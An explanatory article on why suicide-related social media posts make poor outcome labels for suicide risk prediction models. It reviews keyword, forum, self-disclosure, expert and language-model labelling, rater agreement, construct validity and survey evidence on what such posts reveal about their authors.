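# Why suicide-related social media posts make poor outcome labels for suicide risk prediction models

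## Suicide risk, outcome labels and measures of model error

Suicide risk prediction models are computer programs that estimate how likely a person is to have suicidal thoughts or act on them. Some use medical records or questionnaires, but many others use posts on sites such as Reddit and X (formerly Twitter). To build a model from posts, researchers usually collect them, label each one as suicidal or not (or give it a grade), and train a program to reproduce the labels.

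Nora, an invented user, writes on a support forum that she attempted suicide four years ago, no longer thinks about it, and hopes others will hold on. Annotators for *RSD-15K* (2025), a data set of social media posts for suicide risk detection, would label her post "Attempt". Under the data set's rules, they give that label to any post that mentions an earlier attempt, whether or not the author has suicidal thoughts now.

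A model trained on her post has learned at least that writing like hers goes with the label "Attempt". Anyone who reads the post can confirm that it mentions suicide, but whether she is at risk now is a separate matter. Nobody asked her about that, and nobody followed her up to learn whether she later attempted or died by suicide.

### Ideation, plan, attempt and death

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts with a plan. According to *Prevalence of suicidal ideation among married and cohabiting women in Sri Lanka*, some definitions include planning and others treat it as a separate stage. An attempt is a non-fatal act with some intent to die. Death by suicide is by far the rarest of the four outcomes.

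In the United States in 2024, 14.3 million adults seriously thought about suicide, 4.6 million made a plan, 2.2 million made an attempt, and 48,824 people died by suicide, according to *Suicide Data and Statistics* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). That is roughly 290 adults with serious thoughts for every death. *Suicide Deaths*, an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, puts the age-adjusted death rate at 13.7 per 100,000 people, or about 0.014%. SAMHSA (2026), a newer survey from the federal agency for mental health and substance use services, reported serious thoughts of suicide in 5.3% of adults in 2025, plans in 1.8% and attempts in 0.9%. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, the figures were about two to three times as high (10.3%, 5.1% and 2.9%).

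Serious suicidal thoughts and suicide deaths are also most common in different groups. SAMHSA's *Any Mental Illness or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year* (2025) reports pooled survey data from 2022 to 2024, in which 12.8% of adults aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide, compared with 2.5% of those aged 50 or over. These thoughts were slightly less common in men (5.0%) than in women (5.4%). On the CDC page, however, the suicide death rate is highest for people aged 80 and over, and the rate for males is nearly four times that for females. So a model that identified everyone with serious suicidal thoughts would flag mostly people under 50 and slightly more women than men, a poor match for the groups with the highest death rates.

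Most people who think about suicide do not attempt it. Jollant and Leon (2024), in *Suicidal transition rates and their predictors in the adult general population*, pooled seven French telephone surveys of 133,827 adults. Over the previous twelve months, 4.7% reported ideation and 0.5% an attempt; among those with ideation, 7.7% had made an attempt. That share was 13.8% at ages 18 to 25 and 4.8% at ages 56 to 75. The surveys relied on memory and did not define an attempt, so the percentages are imprecise, but the imprecision is far too small to explain the gap between ideation and attempts. Jollant and Leon conclude that researchers should avoid catch-all terms such as "suicidality".

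Their strongest risk factor was a previous attempt, which multiplied the odds of a new one by about 11. Nora's label therefore has some value for predicting her future risk. But the finding applies to people who had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and Nora writes that she has none.

### Content labels and assessed outcomes

Most of these models are supervised, meaning that they learn from examples that each have inputs (such as the words of a post or the times at which a user posts) and an outcome label. A training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Researchers then score the model on examples they held back from training, comparing its outputs with a reference standard, which is the measurement they treat as the truth. The same procedure usually produces both the training labels and the reference standard, so if an annotator misjudges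 Nora and the model reproduces the misjudgement, the model's score goes up.

A content label classifies a post or user based only on what was posted, whether a keyword search or a psychiatrist assigned it. An assessed outcome is measured separately from the posts, through a questionnaire, a clinical interview, or a record of an attempt or death.

Expert labels on posts can be mistaken for clinical assessments. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) had a psychiatrist grade 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit support forum, on a four-level scale. The scale draws on the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a structured set of questions on suicidal ideation and behaviour. Two more psychiatrists graded 20 of the posts, and no two of the three differed by more than one level. Krishnan and colleagues describe their scale as grading the author's risk and distinguish it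 from schemes that grade how harmful the content is, calling the two "not interchangeable constructs". The distinction is right, but the psychiatrists read posts and interviewed nobody. Their agreement is evidence that clinicians read the same text similarly, but it does not show what they would have concluded after talking to the author.

Researchers still use content labels. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026) uses competition data that include 1,635 posts by 153 r/SuicideWatch users, with risk levels assigned by trained annotators. In *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, Di Cara and colleagues (2023) examined 119 data sets covering depression and other conditions as well as suicide. Only 16 had labels validated by something outside the tweets, such as a questionnaire or a news report of a death.

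The unit of analysis can also shift from posts to people. Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, reviewed 75 studies and found 25 that classified posts and then inferred the account owner's mental state "by proxy". Such a model can misjudge many account owners even if it classifies every post correctly.

### Counting a model's errors

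Suppose 1,000 people have each had a clinical interview about suicidal ideation, and a model has flagged some of them based on their posts. The interview is the reference standard, so suicidal ideation is an assessed outcome here.

| | Ideation at interview | No ideation at interview | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model flags | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Model does not flag | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

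The base rate is the share of people who have the outcome, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV), which machine-learning researchers call precision, is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

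"False-prediction rate" could mean either of two figures for this model. The model wrongly flagged 95 of the 950 people without ideation (10%), and those same 95 people made up 70% of its 135 flags. A reader who hears "10%" will probably think the model's flags are nearly always right. From here on, false-prediction rate means the share of flags that are wrong (1 − PPV, here 70%), and false-positive rate has its usual meaning, the share of non-cases flagged (1 − specificity, here 10%).

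Many models produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it becomes a flag. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a cut-off. It is the chance that the model scores a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The 50 cases and 950 non-cases in the table form 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs. If there were no ties, an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the case had the higher score in 42,750 of them. Because each pair has one person from each group, the AUC does not depend on how rare cases are. A model can easily have both a high AUC and a high false-prediction rate when the base rate is low.

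The formulas and the names of their results stay the same if the column heading changes from "ideation at interview" to "annotator marked a post as suicidal". The 80% would then be the share of marked users whom the model found, and some of those users might be like Nora.

### Construct validity

A label has construct validity to the degree that it captures what it is meant to measure, called the construct. Here, the construct is suicidal ideation or suicide risk, which nobody can observe directly.

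The classic psychology paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the usual way to check a test, which is to compare people's results with an independent measure of the same quality. It then discusses cases in which the independent measure is no better than the test. If a psychologist's test agrees with a psychiatrist's rating, and both draw on overlapping samples of behaviour, the agreement shows only that they pick up some common factor. Content labels are an extreme version of this problem because the annotator and the model often read the same words, so the common factor could be little more than vocabulary.

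*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses a similar problem with COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in the US justice system on their risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But an arrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the person does, much as a content label depends on what someone chose to post and how a stranger read it. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms from such systems come from mismatches between a construct and its measure, and that researchers miss these mismatches when they treat the two as the same.

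Good reporting does not fix this. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software for detecting inflammation around tooth roots, compares the main reporting guidelines for such studies. Researchers following these guidelines should describe the reference standard and the annotators' qualifications, but none of the guidelines calls for reporting whether the label was obtained independently of the image that the software reads. Suicide risk researchers could likewise document their annotation in full and still have no information about anyone's mental state beyond the posts.

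### Detecting a present state and predicting a later event

Cronbach and Meehl also distinguish two kinds of validity by when the outside measure is taken. A study concerns concurrent validity if the measure is taken at about the same time as the test, and predictive validity if it is taken later. For suicide risk models, the corresponding tasks are detecting a present state and predicting a later event. The word "prediction" obscures this difference because in machine learning it often means only assigning a category to something the model has not seen before. Di Cara and colleagues use the word this way and warn readers that they do not mean predicting the future.

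A study can predict future events and still use a content label as its outcome. In *Reading Between the Signs*, Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025) set out to predict suicidal ideation and behaviour on a Dutch help forum for 12- to 18-year-olds. Annotators labelled about 700 posts with suicide-related tags, and the researchers added 1,300 posts without such language. They trained a classifier on this set and ran it over the whole forum. A user became a case if the classifier found at least one post expressing suicidal ideation or behaviour, and the prediction model used only what that user had written or interacted with beforehand. The predicted event is therefore a post, so a teenager who had suicidal thoughts but never wrote about them on the forum would count as a non-case.

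The model found 71% of the users who went on to write such a post. Its precision was 0.10, so the false-prediction rate was about 90%, even against this content label. The false-positive rate was much lower, at about 25%, as implied by the reported balanced accuracy of 0.73 (the average of sensitivity and specificity). Blum and colleagues accept the false alarms because they consider missing a case far worse than checking one. That may be true, but it depends on what happens to teenagers after they are flagged.

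Even a model that detected suicidal ideation perfectly would predict suicide poorly. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal ideation and whether they later died by suicide. As a test for later suicide, expressed ideation had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 86%. In the 29 studies that followed groups of people over time, for an average of nine years, the PPV was 1.7%. Among people outside psychiatric settings, who include most social media users, sensitivity fell to 22% and PPV to 0.3%. Results varied widely between studies (sensitivity ranged from 0 to 97%), and such long follow-up is of little use for estimating risk over the next few days. But roughly six in ten of the people who died had not expressed ideation when assessed, so a perfect detector of expressed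 ideation would have missed them.

García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, a review of 18 studies. They write that a model which recognises suicide-related language should not be assumed to predict a future attempt or death, particularly when its reference standard consists of individual posts.

### Why researchers turned to posts

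Despite these problems, posts appeal to researchers partly because they cost less to collect than answers from recruited participants. In the García-Martínez review, the smallest samples had 52 participants, whom researchers had to recruit and ask about their current suicidal thoughts. The largest had 32,558 Twitter users.

The better reason for using social media posts is that they can reach people who are not in treatment. SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026) estimates that only 50.3% of US adults with serious suicidal thoughts in 2024 received any mental health treatment that year. The share was 42.6% among men and 26.1% among people without health insurance. A model built on clinic records has no data on someone who never visits a clinic, and Blum and colleagues point out that teenagers often tell their peers online what they do not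 tell a doctor. Unfortunately, people outside care are also the least likely to have a clinical assessment on file. Researchers have to find them and ask them to get an assessed outcome, which takes time and money that a content label saves.

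## How researchers turn posts into suicide risk labels

Chancellor, Sumner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Suicide Risk and Protective Factors in Online Support Forum Posts* that social media data contain no clinically validated signs of distress, so researchers have to generate the labels themselves. They can match keywords, count everyone who posts in a support forum, search for users who disclose a diagnosis or an attempt, or have people or a language model rate severity. For many data sets, researchers use a quick method to find candidates and a slower one to rate them. Posts that the first method misses are never rated.

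### Keywords and phrases

In the simplest method, a researcher writes a list of words and phrases, and a program labels every post that contains one of them as suicidal. Posts without a match become the comparison group. The program gives a song lyric and a farewell message the same label if both contain a listed phrase, and it misses suicidal people who avoid the listed words.

Researchers can also use keywords only to select posts for people to read. *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018) summarises a study in which Vioulès and colleagues searched Twitter for phrases based on professional lists of risk factors and warning signs. Researchers then rated 500 of the tweets on a four-level scale of distress, and a psychologist checked 55 of them.

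Zuromski, Low and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting suicide risk among U.S. servicemembers and veterans*, labelled posts from RallyPoint, a social network for US military personnel and veterans. They started with about 5.3 million public posts and wrote many rough rules, some to flag words linked to suicide or to risk factors such as post-traumatic stress disorder, and others to rule out advertisements. A program combined the rules into a probability that each post described suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and people read the posts with the highest probabilities. The team tested a codebook on 500 posts, revised it and had two people label each of 2,000 more. It also trained outside annotators, who labelled another 6,000. A post counted as positive only if it explicitly mentioned the writer's own suicidal thoughts or behaviour, so a post about a friend's suicide was normally negative.

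Removing duplicates left 7,967 posts. The researchers wrote another 482 (230 suicidal, 252 not) to give the model more examples, bringing the published total to 8,449. None of the posts they wrote went into the test set. Many of the negative examples were also about mental health because the rules had favoured posts likely to mention suicide.

In the test set, the best model flagged 146 posts, of which human labellers had marked 94 as positive, giving a precision of 0.64. Its sensitivity was 0.85. These are decent figures for finding posts that meet the codebook's definition, but that definition covers both a current plan and an attempt in the writer's youth. Zuromski and colleagues list this as a limitation; they had too few positive posts to separate the two. They plan to use the flags to show people a message about mental health resources, which users can scroll past, and a broad label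 seems reasonable for that.

### Posting in a support forum

Researchers can label users instead of posts by picking a forum and treating everyone who has posted there as a possible case. The best-known example is the University of Maryland data set, which Shing and colleagues built from a nearly complete archive of public Reddit posts up to August 2015. Among users with at least ten posts, they found 11,129 who had posted in r/SuicideWatch at least once.

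The forum's description invites both people with suicidal thoughts and anyone worried about someone else. The second group may be small, since Chancellor and colleagues manually reviewed a sample of 1,000 r/SuicideWatch posts and found only about ten that asked for help on someone else's behalf or were about bereavement. A bigger weakness is that a single post from any point in the archive is enough to count someone as a case. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022), which reuses the data, calls forum posting "weak positive evidence", and that seems about right.

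For their comparison group, Shing and colleagues chose users who had never posted in r/SuicideWatch or any of more than 20 other mental health forums. Nobody asked these users about suicidal thoughts either. If they were like US adults overall, about one in 20 would have had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year. The true share may be lower because the researchers excluded people who discuss their mental health in those forums. That exclusion also makes the two groups easier to tell apart by topic alone.

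### Self-disclosure checked by readers

The Maryland method adapts one that Coppersmith and colleagues developed on Twitter. They searched for statements such as "I have been diagnosed with" followed by a condition, and readers then removed jokes and other statements that did not look genuine. They treated the remaining users as cases and users who had made no such statement as controls. Coppersmith's group later used the same approach to find people who said they had attempted suicide.

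Self-disclosure has an advantage over keywords and forum membership because users are at least describing their own history. However, readers can judge only whether a statement looks sincere. Shing and colleagues note that researchers cannot verify the diagnosis or tell whether a control has the condition too. Timing also matters for suicide attempts. Nora would be a true case of a past attempt, but whether she counts as a current case depends on what the researchers want the label to mean.

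### Severity ratings by experts and crowd workers

For some users, Shing and colleagues based the labels on more than forum membership. Four volunteer experts in suicide risk assessment, including a clinician in emergency psychiatry, read the r/SuicideWatch posts of 245 users and rated each user's risk as none, low, moderate or severe. "Severe" meant the rater believed the person was at high risk of attempting suicide in the near future. Crowd workers, members of the public paid small sums for online tasks, rated 865 users, including the same 245.

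Raters saw each user's posts in batches of up to five, and the user got the highest rating that any batch received. Raters also had instructions never to lower a rating. If a user's early post suggested severe risk and they later wrote that the danger had passed, they were still rated "severe". So the label describes the worst moment in a user's posting history, although it is defined as risk in the near future.

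The experts agreed well, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.84 between the two experts who had detailed instructions and 0.77 between the two who had only the category definitions. Among the crowd workers it was 0.55. Of the 245 users whom both groups rated, the experts' consensus was "severe" for 44 and the crowd's was "severe" for 96, but those 96 included only 34 of the experts' 44.

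In *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task*, Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues (2019) turned the data into a competition with 621 of the users who had crowd labels. They expected the expert labels to be more accurate, but they used crowd labels for both training and testing so that the two sets would match and they could create new test data cheaply (a crowd rating cost nine cents on average). As a result, a system that corrected the crowd's mistakes would have lost points. The winning system for r/SuicideWatch posts had a macro F1 of 0.48. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the four risk levels.

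Some later researchers have used these user ratings to label posts. In the version of the data described in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of Suicide Ideation Detection using Deep Learning* (2022), every post gets its author's rating. A user with one alarming post and four mild ones therefore contributes five "severe" posts. More than half of the posts there are "severe", compared with 42% of the users in the competition. The paper attributes the high share to the forum that the posts come from, but applying each user's rating to all their posts probably contributes too. At least in the expert-rated sample, users with severe ratings had written about twice as many r/SuicideWatch posts as those rated "none".

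### C-SSRS categories and the 2024 challenge

Many newer data sets replace these general risk levels with categories based on the C-SSRS. Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality* that the scale had to be adapted for Reddit. A user might describe past suicidal thoughts to encourage someone else, and the C-SSRS would class that as ideation. The researchers therefore used categories for ideation, behaviour and attempt, plus "Supportive" for such users and "Indication" for weaker signs.

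They created the "Supportive" label for users like Nora, but several later data sets don't have it as a separate label. Researchers at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University dropped it because they were labelling posts and considered it a category for comments on other people's posts. Krishnan and colleagues merged it into "Indicator", their lowest level.

A competition at the 2024 IEEE BigData conference used the Hong Kong team's labels. Entrants received 500 labelled posts and 1,500 unlabelled ones, and had to sort new posts into "Indicator", "Ideation", "Behavior" and "Attempt". The organisers scored entrants on test sets of 100 posts.

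The data combine several of the methods above. The Hong Kong researchers collected r/SuicideWatch posts from 2020 and 2021, kept only users whose posts contained certain suicide-related or negative terms, and picked 500 of those users at random. A small team that included graduate students then rated them. The researchers treated each user's last post as representing that person's latest state. But that post could have been a day or a year old when the collection ended, and some people presumably stop posting because they feel better.

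Yang, Leonard and colleagues (2025) extended the data to 2,999 posts in *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media*. They kept the 500 existing labels, took 1,600 unlabelled posts from the Hong Kong team and collected 899 more from r/SuicideWatch. One faculty member and four undergraduates, all in computer science, labelled these 2,499 posts. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa (a measure similar to alpha) of 0.56. The best model had a weighted F1 of 0.75, an average in which larger classes count for more.

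The category definitions are a more serious problem than the raters' qualifications. "Attempt" means that a post explicitly mentions a past attempt, and such posts made up 8.5% of the data. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe this class as more urgent for monitoring and intervention than "Ideation". Their example does sound urgent, because the writer wants to die now and has survived an earlier attempt, but Nora's post would get the same label. Their "Indicator" class is defined as containing no explicit expression about suicide, yet the example is a general comment on why people die by suicide.

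Moving the C-SSRS from interviews to posts also changes what a missing answer means. An interviewer who asks about a plan gets a reply, though not always an honest one. Under the definitions Yang and colleagues use, a post is "Ideation" if it expresses suicidal thoughts but no plan, and "Behavior" if it includes a plan. If someone has a plan but mentions only suicidal thoughts, their post gets the lower label.

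Giving raters more to read helps only partly. *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset* (2025) adds the user's posting history and the comments below each post, again uses four labels based on the C-SSRS, and reports that the comments help language models identify and predict users' risk levels. The extra text may reveal a plan that one post left out, but it is still limited to what people chose to write on Reddit.

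### Labels from language models

The 2024 challenge included 1,500 unlabelled posts, which teams could use a model to label. One team prompted a large language model to do this, then trained smaller models on the resulting labels, known as pseudo-labels. Blum and colleagues similarly used a classifier to label posts from the Dutch forum they studied.

Researchers write a prompt that defines the risk levels, and a language model assigns one to each post. The comparison group comes from the posts the researchers include, often those from the same forum that the model puts in the lowest level. The method is attractive because it is cheap. The most accurate model that Krishnan and colleagues tested cost about a dollar per 1,000 posts.

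Researchers check labels from language models against those from human raters. In *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025), psychologists and trained C-SSRS assessors scored 1,200 r/SuicideWatch posts from 0 to 6, and five language models then scored the same posts. Comparing the scores can show whether a model is a good substitute for the raters. But even a model that matches them perfectly cannot tell from a post how its author is doing if the raters themselves cannot.

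*Beyond the Flag*, by Krishnan and colleagues, is the most careful example here. The researchers found their 516 posts by browsing r/SuicideWatch for a week in May 2026. Once they had enough posts at some severity levels, they favoured posts that seemed to belong to the others, so the mix doesn't show how common each level is on the forum. The psychiatrist who graded the posts wrote the definitions of the four levels and the prompt for the models before he started grading. He put 212 posts in "Attempt", which covers past and imminent attempts as well as other signs of acute crisis.

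The researchers gave language models this clinical prompt and compared them with OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for self-harm content without clinical definitions. The best language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached a macro F1 of 0.562, compared with at most 0.395 for the moderation service and 0.238 for random guessing. The moderation service rated too many posts as "Attempt", including 69 of the 123 that the psychiatrist had put in "Behavior". Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same level as the psychiatrist for 59% of posts.

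The experiment does not establish that the clinical wording explains the difference, although the paper's subtitle credits "clinical framing" with closing the gap. A moderation service and a general-purpose language model are different systems, and Krishnan and colleagues never ran the same model with and without the clinical definitions. They acknowledge this and say that test is the first thing they would add. They did try three versions of the clinical prompt on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the scores barely moved (0.508 to 0.526). The exact phrasing of a detailed prompt therefore seems to matter little, but the study did not measure how much the clinical detail itself contributes.

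The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, the prompt and the labels. Showing Claude Haiku 4.5 examples of his grading brought its ordering of severity closer to his, as one would expect if the task is to imitate a particular clinician. The models did much better on a second set, made up of 405 single sentences that a clinician had written to fit the categories. Real posts are long and messy, and their authors did not write them to fit a rating scale.

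Newer competitions also require explanations. Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues (2024) gave entrants each Reddit user's predetermined risk level and asked them to find supporting passages with language models. IEEE BigData's *IEEE Big Data Cup 2026* (2026), which uses 2,515 r/SuicideWatch posts by 237 users, requires both the risk level and the evidence. Such passages could help a clinician see why a model flagged someone. But when the risk level is given in advance, the model has to find support for it whether or not the level is correct.

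### Agreement and validity

The usual evidence for the quality of a label is that several raters chose it independently. Simple percentages overstate this, because raters sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark about half of 100 posts as suicidal and agree on 85. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance agreement, and can be used with more than two raters.

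| Data set | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---:|
| Maryland, Shing and colleagues | Four suicide risk experts | alpha 0.81 |
| Maryland, Shing and colleagues | Crowd workers | alpha 0.55 |
| RallyPoint, Zuromski and colleagues | Research team | alpha 0.73 |
| RallyPoint, Zuromski and colleagues | Trained outside annotators | alpha 0.65 |
| Yang and colleagues | Five computer science staff and students | kappa 0.56 |
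| *RSD-15K* | Trained annotators | kappa 0.72 |
| *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* | Psychologists and C-SSRS assessors | kappa 0.82 |
| 2026 challenge, IEEE BigData | Experts | kappa 0.84 |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | weighted kappa 0.94–0.96 |

These figures can't be compared directly because the scales, posts and statistics differ. The highest figures come from only 20 posts, and a single psychiatrist graded the other 496. These highest figures are also weighted, so a disagreement of one level counts a ninth as much as a disagreement of three. Each pair of psychiatrists gave different levels to two or three of the 20 posts.

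Agreement measures reliability, which is how consistently raters apply a label. Low reliability reduces validity, because when two raters label the same post differently, at least one of them must be wrong. High reliability is much less informative about validity. Under the RallyPoint codebook, raters treat past and present suicidal thoughts alike. Two raters who followed it perfectly would have an alpha of 1, and both would mark Nora's post as positive. Their agreement would show that the rule is clear, but not whether she is having suicidal thoughts now.

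Using clinicians as raters does not remove this problem. Extra raters help with individual mistakes, such as one person misreading a sentence, but not with an error that everyone shares. If a man with a suicide plan writes only that he is tired of everything, three psychiatrists may well agree that his post shows passive ideation, because none of them knows about the plan or can ask him about it. Training can raise agreement without adding information about the person who wrote the post. Krishnan and colleagues skipped practice rounds for their two extra psychiatrists because practice would have pulled them towards the first psychiatrist's reading of the scale.

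Even researchers who take validity seriously can end up measuring agreement between raters instead. Chancellor and colleagues designed their labelling scheme around construct validity, using public health records and expert knowledge to choose which risk and protective factors to include. This is good evidence that the scheme covers sensible topics. But to evaluate what they call internal validity, they had two raters label the same posts and calculated how often the raters agreed.

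Shing and colleagues offer the best defence of expert labels. They accept that they cannot validate their experts' ratings without health records, outcomes or questionnaires. But they argue that psychiatric diagnosis is largely pattern recognition by clinicians, so a model that reproduces clinicians' judgement could be very useful even if it never predicts an outcome. This is a fair point about clinical judgement, and such a model could help moderators decide which posts to read first. It is a weaker defence of the labels, because a clinician making a diagnosis can normally question the patient, and these experts had only text.

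Other researchers also acknowledge the limits of their work. Zirikly and colleagues had no data on suicide attempts or deaths, and say their competition establishes at minimum "face validity", meaning the approach looks plausible. Krishnan and colleagues write in their limitations section that what they measure "is not suicide risk".

Researchers can get better evidence by linking posts to health records, although this is hard to do. Shing and colleagues cite a study in which Padrez and colleagues asked 5,256 Facebook and Twitter users in a hospital emergency department for permission to link their posts to their health records. Nearly 40% agreed.

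## What a post about suicide shows, and fails to show, about its author

Most tweets that mention suicide do not describe the writer's own suicidal thoughts. Some of the best counts come from research on how media content affects suicide rates. For *Detecting Potentially Harmful and Protective Suicide-Related Content on Twitter* (2022), Metzler, Baginski and colleagues collected English-language US tweets containing "suicide", "suicidal" or one of 20 phrases about a man or woman taking their own life. They excluded some common irrelevant uses, such as a film title and "political suicide". One of the researchers sorted a random sample of 996 tweets by hand. For *Association of 7 million+ tweets featuring suicide-related content with daily calls* (2023), Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues used a model trained on the team's labels to sort 7.15 million tweets from 2016 to 2018, this time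 including retweets.

| Content of the tweet | Hand-sorted sample, Metzler and colleagues | Model's labels, daily average, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Personal story of suicidal thoughts or an attempt, no sign of coping | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Personal story of coping or recovery | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Report of a suicide death | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| Raising awareness of the problem | 12.5% | 15.4% |
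| Prevention message | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| Everything else | 58.3% | about 55% |

Labeling by keyword would mark all of these tweets as suicidal. Only the top row clearly describes someone in distress, and even there the person may not be the author, because the category includes stories about other people. The model's figure of 2.4% for this category is too low because it missed many such tweets. Metzler and colleagues' corrected estimate is 5.1%.

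The model also performed worst on personal suicidal thoughts, with an F1 of 0.55 compared with 0.69 to 0.85 for the other main categories. It was much better at separating tweets about actual suicide from those that used the word in some other way, with an accuracy of about 88%. This suggests that a program can recognise the topic more reliably than it can tell whose thoughts a tweet describes.

Personal stories were so rare partly because the search terms included no first-person phrases, such as wanting to die. But a study that did search for such phrases got a similar result. *Public Surveillance of Social Media for Suicide Using Advanced Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2023) used 55 Japanese keywords, some about wanting to end one's life and others as broad as "depression". Two research assistants read 30,000 randomly chosen matches and judged that 7.5% showed an actual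 suicide risk. If they were right every time, a label based on these keywords would be wrong for about 92% of the posts it flagged.

### Jokes, supporters and past crises

Human readers can set aside news reports and awareness campaigns fairly easily, but jokes are harder. In the American sample, 34% of posts were off-topic, a category that includes jokes, metaphors, song titles and news of suicide bombings. The annotators also used it for people who called themselves suicidal to exaggerate a feeling, even when it was unclear whether they were serious. That rule is sensible for a study of what the public sees, but it could exclude true cases from a study looking for people at risk. Spates, Ye and Johnson (2020), in *I just might kill myself*, read 4,524 Twitter messages and found that people often wrote of wanting to die, mostly in ways that appeared non-threatening. That judgment is still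 a reader's impression and could be wrong, since people sometimes joke about things they mean.

Supporters and bereaved people use many of the same words as people at risk. The prevention category included tweets telling others that they matter or urging people to be there for a friend. Twelve of the 996 tweets described someone's experience of losing a person to suicide. A bereaved author may be at risk too, but a tweet about grief is weak evidence of that. Posts by supporters and bereaved people are a much smaller problem on r/SuicideWatch, where Chancellor and colleagues found very few of them, than on Twitter.

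People describing a past crisis are the hardest group to classify, because they are writing about their own suicidal thoughts or attempts. Nora would belong in the "coping" category. The hand-sorted sample had 89 personal stories, of which 26 (29%) were about coping. If a researcher removed all the news, campaigns and jokes, then labelled every remaining personal story as suicidal, up to three in ten of those labels would still be wrong. The true figure could be lower, because a tweet needed only a sense of hope or a mention of recovery to count as coping, and people can cope with suicidal thoughts they still have.

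### Surveys of people who post about suicide

Posts carry some information about their authors. Sueki (2015) surveyed 1,000 young Twitter users in Japan and compared those who had tweeted certain phrases with those who had not. Marchant, Hawton and colleagues (2018) list the results as odds ratios in *Correction*, which contains the corrected tables of a review on internet use and self-harm. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

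| History of | Had tweeted about wanting to die | Had tweeted a phrase that named suicide outright |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicidal ideation | 2.53 (1.61–3.99) | not listed |
| Suicide plan | 2.55 (1.56–4.17) | 1.92 (1.07–3.46) |
| Suicide attempt | 1.67 (0.95–2.94) | 3.48 (1.89–6.42) |

What people tweeted mattered more than how much they used Twitter, since neither having an account nor tweeting every day made a difference. Wording also mattered. Tweets that named suicide outright were fairly strongly linked to a past attempt, while the link for tweets about wanting to die was weak enough to be chance.

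Even with a strong odds ratio, many labels can be wrong. If 5% of the users who had never named suicide in this way had attempted it, an odds ratio of 3.48 would mean that about 15% of the users who had named it had made an attempt. That is three times as high, but labelling all of them as having attempted suicide would be wrong for the other 85%. Sueki's outcomes also included past experiences, so someone who had a plan at 17 and none at 24 would count towards these odds ratios. The odds ratios therefore cannot show whether the tweets and the suicidal thoughts came at the same time.

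*Suicide Communication on Social Media and Its Psychological Mechanisms* (Cheng, Kwok and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to measuring users' current mental state. The 2014 survey asked 989 users of Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, whether they had told others there in the past year that they wanted to kill themselves. Of these, 119 (12%) said they had, and most of them answered "sometimes". On a scale of suicidal ideation from 8 to 32, these 119 users scored 14.5 on average, and the rest scored 11.1. The 119 were also more depressed, anxious and stressed than the rest.

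This is a large difference, but the scores overlap. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, the questionnaire would separate the two groups with an AUC of roughly 0.75. The average score among those who had posted was also nearer the bottom of the scale than the top, so many of them probably had mild suicidal thoughts or none when they took the survey.

Cheng and colleagues also tested explanations of why people post about suicide. A statistical model in which other kinds of distress led to posting only through suicidal ideation fitted the answers poorly. The best-fitting model also included direct links to posting from general distress and from using blogs and forums. Posting was correlated slightly more strongly with depression (0.31) than with ideation (0.28). So a post that mentions wanting to die may be a sign of distress more than of suicidal thoughts in particular.

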